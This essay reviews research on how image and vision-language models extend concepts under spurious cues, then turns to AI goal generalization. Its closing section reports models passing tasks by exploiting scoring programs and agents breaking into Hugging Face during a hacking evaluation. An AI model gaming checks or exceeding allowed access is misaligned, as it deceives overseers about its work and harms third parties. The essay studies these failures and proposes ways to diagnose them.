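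A developer should therefore not choose between DivDis and ACE because one scores a few points higher on HappyFaces. The value of *K* also depends on the network, since a larger model may recognize birds and ignore backgrounds more easily. A ranking from a small network may change with a large one, even on the same pictures.

### From ImageNet to leaves, eyes and camera traps

ImageNet offers a longer record of how far success on one test carries over to others. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, further trained 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 57 to 83 percent on each of six practical tasks. Experts collected the images for these tasks, whereas most standard tests use images from the web.

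The table covers the networks that score above 70 percent on ImageNet. A slope of 0.29 means that a network scoring 10 points higher on ImageNet tends to score about 2.9 points higher on the new task.

| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
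| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A flat line could mean that the task is too easy to separate good networks from better ones. This explains the flat line for the satellite images, where every network above 60 percent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 percent. The eye images need another explanation, because extra training data, larger images and more varied alterations of the training images raised the score noticeably, while newer network designs with better ImageNet scores brought little improvement.

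Resemblance to ImageNet also predicted transfer poorly. Photographs of leaves look more like ImageNet than microscope images of proteins do, yet the slope for proteins was much steeper. Scores on the other practical tasks were more useful. For five of the six tasks, a network's average on the other five helped predict its accuracy even after Fang and colleagues accounted for its ImageNet score. This favors testing a concept extrapolation method on several dissimilar problems over perfecting it on one.

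The networks in this study also had thousands of labeled examples of each new task, an advantage that a system extending legal equality to a new kind of case would lack. If gains often fail to transfer from one labeled image task to another, there is little reason to assume that they will transfer from tests on faces to problems involving values.

### The waterbird mistake in a larger model

Failures found in simple tests may be more likely than rankings to hold for more capable systems. CLIP, the network that learned from images paired with text, can classify pictures without training on the task. The user writes a description of each category, and CLIP chooses the one that best matches the picture. Because CLIP never trains on the Waterbirds training set, the artificial correlation in that set cannot mislead it.

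OpenAI's CLIP learned from web photographs, in which ducks are usually on water. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognized 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent of those on land. It recognized 99.1 percent of landbirds on land and 90.5 percent of those on water. *SAGE* (2025) attributes the errors to a mismatch between pictures and text. CLIP has learned to associate the words "a photo of a landbird" with land, although they don't mention a background, so a duck in a field can match them better than it matches the correct description.

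CLIP was trained on 400 million image and text pairs, compared with a few thousand labeled pictures in Waterbirds. It still showed the failure, though its training data probably included many ducks on grass. Armstrong's warning about prior exposure raises the opposite worry, that such a model does well only because it has seen the test pictures or similar ones. This explains at most part of CLIP's performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that accuracy did not fall significantly when models were trained without the images most similar to several standard tests.

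HappyFaces might expose a different weakness in CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was less affected by spurious visual cues than simple linear classifiers were, but was significantly worse at handling printed words in images and ambiguous category names such as "crane". Larger versions did better. A large model could therefore recognize a smile but still classify the image by its caption.

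### Looking for cues that mislead CLIP

Waterbirds was not designed for models like CLIP, and a model that passes it may rely on other cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for such cues in real photographs. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. Then they used a version of CLIP to find animals it recognized much better on one background than on another.

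The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal. It has 7,174 photographs with the backgrounds where that model did best and 5,926 with the backgrounds where it did worst. The model recognized 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 percent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8 percent against the sky to 41.8 percent in trees. All the other CLIP models the researchers tried also did worse on the harder backgrounds.

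Networks trained only on ImageNet were less affected, although CLIP is usually found to be more robust. The comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues deliberately selected the photographs using CLIP's mistakes. They pointed out that earlier tests had the opposite bias, since their designers had aimed them at ImageNet networks. Each family of models looks more robust on a test built from the other family's errors. A tester who wants to know how a new model extends its concepts therefore has to search for that model's own misleading cues, and should not use the result to rank it against other kinds of model.

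Selection also exaggerates the drop for the model used to choose the animals. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if that model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. With about 130 to 160 photographs per group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. But chance cannot explain most of the effect, because the model's accuracy fell by 30 points overall and other CLIP models also showed large drops.

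Larger models had smaller drops in accuracy. The table shows five models of increasing size, all trained on the same 2 billion image-text pairs. The last column is the error rate on the harder backgrounds divided by the error rate on the easier ones, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
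| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The largest model made about half as many mistakes as the smallest on both kinds of background. An unusual background still nearly doubled the largest model's error rate. Increasing model size improved animal recognition, but these figures don't show that it made the models rely less on the background.

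Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, questioned whether backgrounds explain the drop. They grouped the parts of each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP, and measured how much this weakened the picture's match with the chosen description. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay in the background. The share of such mistakes was similarly small in the easier and harder groups, at 6.23 and 7.26 percent. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

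The extra errors may not all come from reliance on the background, since the harder photographs may also show animals in unusual poses or at unusual distances. However, the method may underestimate the background's influence, because a model can rely mainly on the animal and still use the background to choose between two similar species.

Another experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this suspicion. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 categories into 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing errors may account for some of the loss, but backgrounds probably matter more than the 7 percent figure suggests.

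### Does making models larger help?

A much larger comparison found almost no benefit from model size when two misleading cues were present. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, along with an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the scene and the object may suggest the wrong answer.

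The first two rows of the table are rank correlations, where 1 would mean that models with more parameters or data always scored higher. The last row compares models that differ only in size.

| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

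Despite the average loss on UrbanCars, greater model size did not reliably help or consistently hurt. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13. ImageNet accuracy also predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars poorly. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent.

These results conflict with CounterAnimal, where larger models had smaller drops and more data made little difference. Part of the conflict may come from the scores, because Wang and colleagues measured a difference between two groups of photographs, whereas Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst of eight groups. Worst-group accuracy can be low for a reason unrelated to scenes or cows. For example, a model that is slightly biased toward the word "truck" over "sedan" will misclassify many city cars wherever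 they are. Reporting all eight accuracies would show how much of the 31.2 percent was due to such a bias.

Both studies found that careful selection of training data helps. On UrbanCars, models trained on one filtered set of 2 billion examples averaged 78.7 percent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered examples. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the models. Clymer and colleagues' larger language models did not reliably avoid wrong rules either.

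Models that answer questions about images make the same kind of mistake. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from GPT-4o's errors on real photographs and identified 124 types of misleading cue. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1 percent of the resulting questions correctly. Training on artificial examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, and the researchers suggest that the models learned a general tendency to use the whole image.

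If so, both the failure and the remedy carried over. But a model could also learn that the obvious answer to this kind of question is usually wrong. Adding questions whose obvious answer is right would help distinguish these two explanations. The scores are from 2025 and may not describe current models.

### Would an AI that can do science solve the problem itself?

The problem may disappear in the systems that matter most. One reader of Armstrong's CoinRun results argued that AI becomes extremely dangerous around the point where it can reliably do science and engineering, since it could then improve itself. Scientists constantly have to notice when a model has stopped working. For example, physicists cannot in practice calculate a cell's behavior from the laws for its particles, so chemists and biologists use other models, each valid within limits. A system that could not handle splintered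 concepts would be a bad scientist and, on this argument, not much of a threat.

An AI that reasoned like a capable scientist would realize, when it first saw a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, that "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fit its past rewards. It would give each a similar probability and look for an easy way to tell them apart, by trying each or asking a person. If it was trying to learn what people want, it would treat its model of their wishes like any other uncertain model. It would avoid drastic actions where that model might fail, and would do research to improve it.

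The argument is convincing about detection, because an AI that can tell when a theory of gases no longer applies has much of what it needs to tell when a description of human wishes no longer applies. The argument also suggests that more capable systems will not have some of the failures seen in small agents. For example, an agent that never represents the coin is missing something a good scientist would notice.

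The argument that a more capable AI could work out what people meant does not show that it would care. The fuller version of the argument assumes an AI that is already trying to learn and satisfy human preferences, and its proponent expects disaster from an AI whose goal people wrote down and fixed in advance. But whether training produces an AI that wants to know what people meant is a large part of the problem. A system that pursues "go to the right" could understand that its designers wanted the coin, just as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law while looking for a way around it. Armstrong likewise distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would consider best from one that follows it.

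The proposed experiment of trying both goals would not have shown the agent which was right, because the agent received no rewards in the CoinRun levels that ACE explored. It would have needed a person to tell it. Measurements also can't settle whether a new kind of being should have rights, the way they can settle a scientific dispute about gases.

It is also unclear whether an AI has to be good at science before it can do serious harm. The proponent allows for exceptions, such as superhuman persuasion or control of weapons. Armstrong goes further and thinks AI could become very powerful without the general ability to extend concepts. If he is right, AI could become dangerous before it has the ability that is supposed to make it safe.

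### Armstrong's claim about strong generalization

In 2026 Armstrong called this general ability "strong generalization", meaning the mix of skills that lets people work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He claimed that current language models lack it and will probably not develop it. In his view, engineers keep adding data and building harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory and tools) but never supply the missing ability.

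Success on benchmarks gives some reason to doubt this claim. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved about as many ConceptARC grids as people did when it received the grids as text. Armstrong himself acknowledges that language models succeed on almost any benchmark, including those made up of long tasks.

He replies that this success is not generalization. He argues that once engineers target a problem, they can usually modify an AI to solve it, and the weakness reappears elsewhere. Results from Mondorf and colleagues partly fit this view. The models they tested did much worse on newly generated puzzles than on the public ones, though the new puzzles may also have been harder.

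Armstrong's reply also makes his claim difficult to test. If a low score shows that a model lacks strong generalization and a high score shows only that engineers have patched it, no score could count against his claim. He acknowledged that both sides can treat the same evidence as confirmation.

A fairer test would compare each model's first score on a new type of problem, before developers have had time to prepare, with the scores of equally unprepared people on the same problem. Tests such as *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, are therefore most informative when they are new. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. One commenter suggested household robots as a test that stays unfamiliar, because every home is different and people keep moving things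 around.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show whether a system can extend values to new situations. Each game hides its goal at first, but it has a definite winning condition, and players find out when they have met it. Winning takes skill, including at inferring goals, but a system can guess the goal, act, and use the game's feedback to correct its guess.

A designer could adapt such games to test more than skill. In the early levels, for example, opening a gate would always free a trapped animal and end the level. In the later levels, one gate would free the animal, another would end the level, and the game would no longer signal success. The designer would ask people beforehand which gate they would want the player to open. A system that had mastered every standard game might still open the wrong gate, or fail to ask which one to open.

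Armstrong's case for studying values does not depend on his doubts about current models. He says the work becomes more urgent if these models begin to generalize strongly, because people will need to build the extension of values into AI systems before the systems' other abilities grow much further.

### When a model cheats on its task

Current systems sometimes succeed in ways their testers did not want. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that this estimate, called the time horizon, depended on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust.

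For example, suppose a model completes 40 of 100 eight-hour tasks properly and passes another 20 by exploiting the scoring program. Counting those 20 as successes gives a success rate of 60 percent and a horizon longer than eight hours. Counting them as failures gives 40 percent and a horizon shorter than eight hours. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, and a horizon of exactly eight hours.

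This may be a failure to extend the concept of the task. If doing the work and passing the checks almost always went together in training, the rewards fit both "do the task" and "satisfy the scorer". A faulty scoring program separates these two concepts, as a smiling face marked SAD separates the expression from the word. The model then satisfies the scorer instead of doing the task as its developers intended.

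But the same behavior could have other causes. The model may have the right concept of what the testers want but the wrong goal, pursuing a high score because training rewarded it. The instructions may also have been unclear about which shortcuts were allowed, just as a programmer may be unsure whether a task permits using an existing library. Or the model may try the honest approach, fail, and resort to the only method that works.

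The same question arises from a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The break-in alone is not enough to tell whether the agents understood that nobody wanted this or thought it was part of the task.

Testers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could state plainly that a particular shortcut is forbidden and see whether the model stops using it. If it does, unclear instructions were probably the cause. They could give it tasks it can easily do honestly, to see whether it cheats only when stuck. They could show it a record of another system using the shortcut and ask whether that system did what its user wanted. A model that answers no and then takes the same shortcut can apply the right concept when judging other systems, so more examples of what the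 task means would probably not change its behavior.
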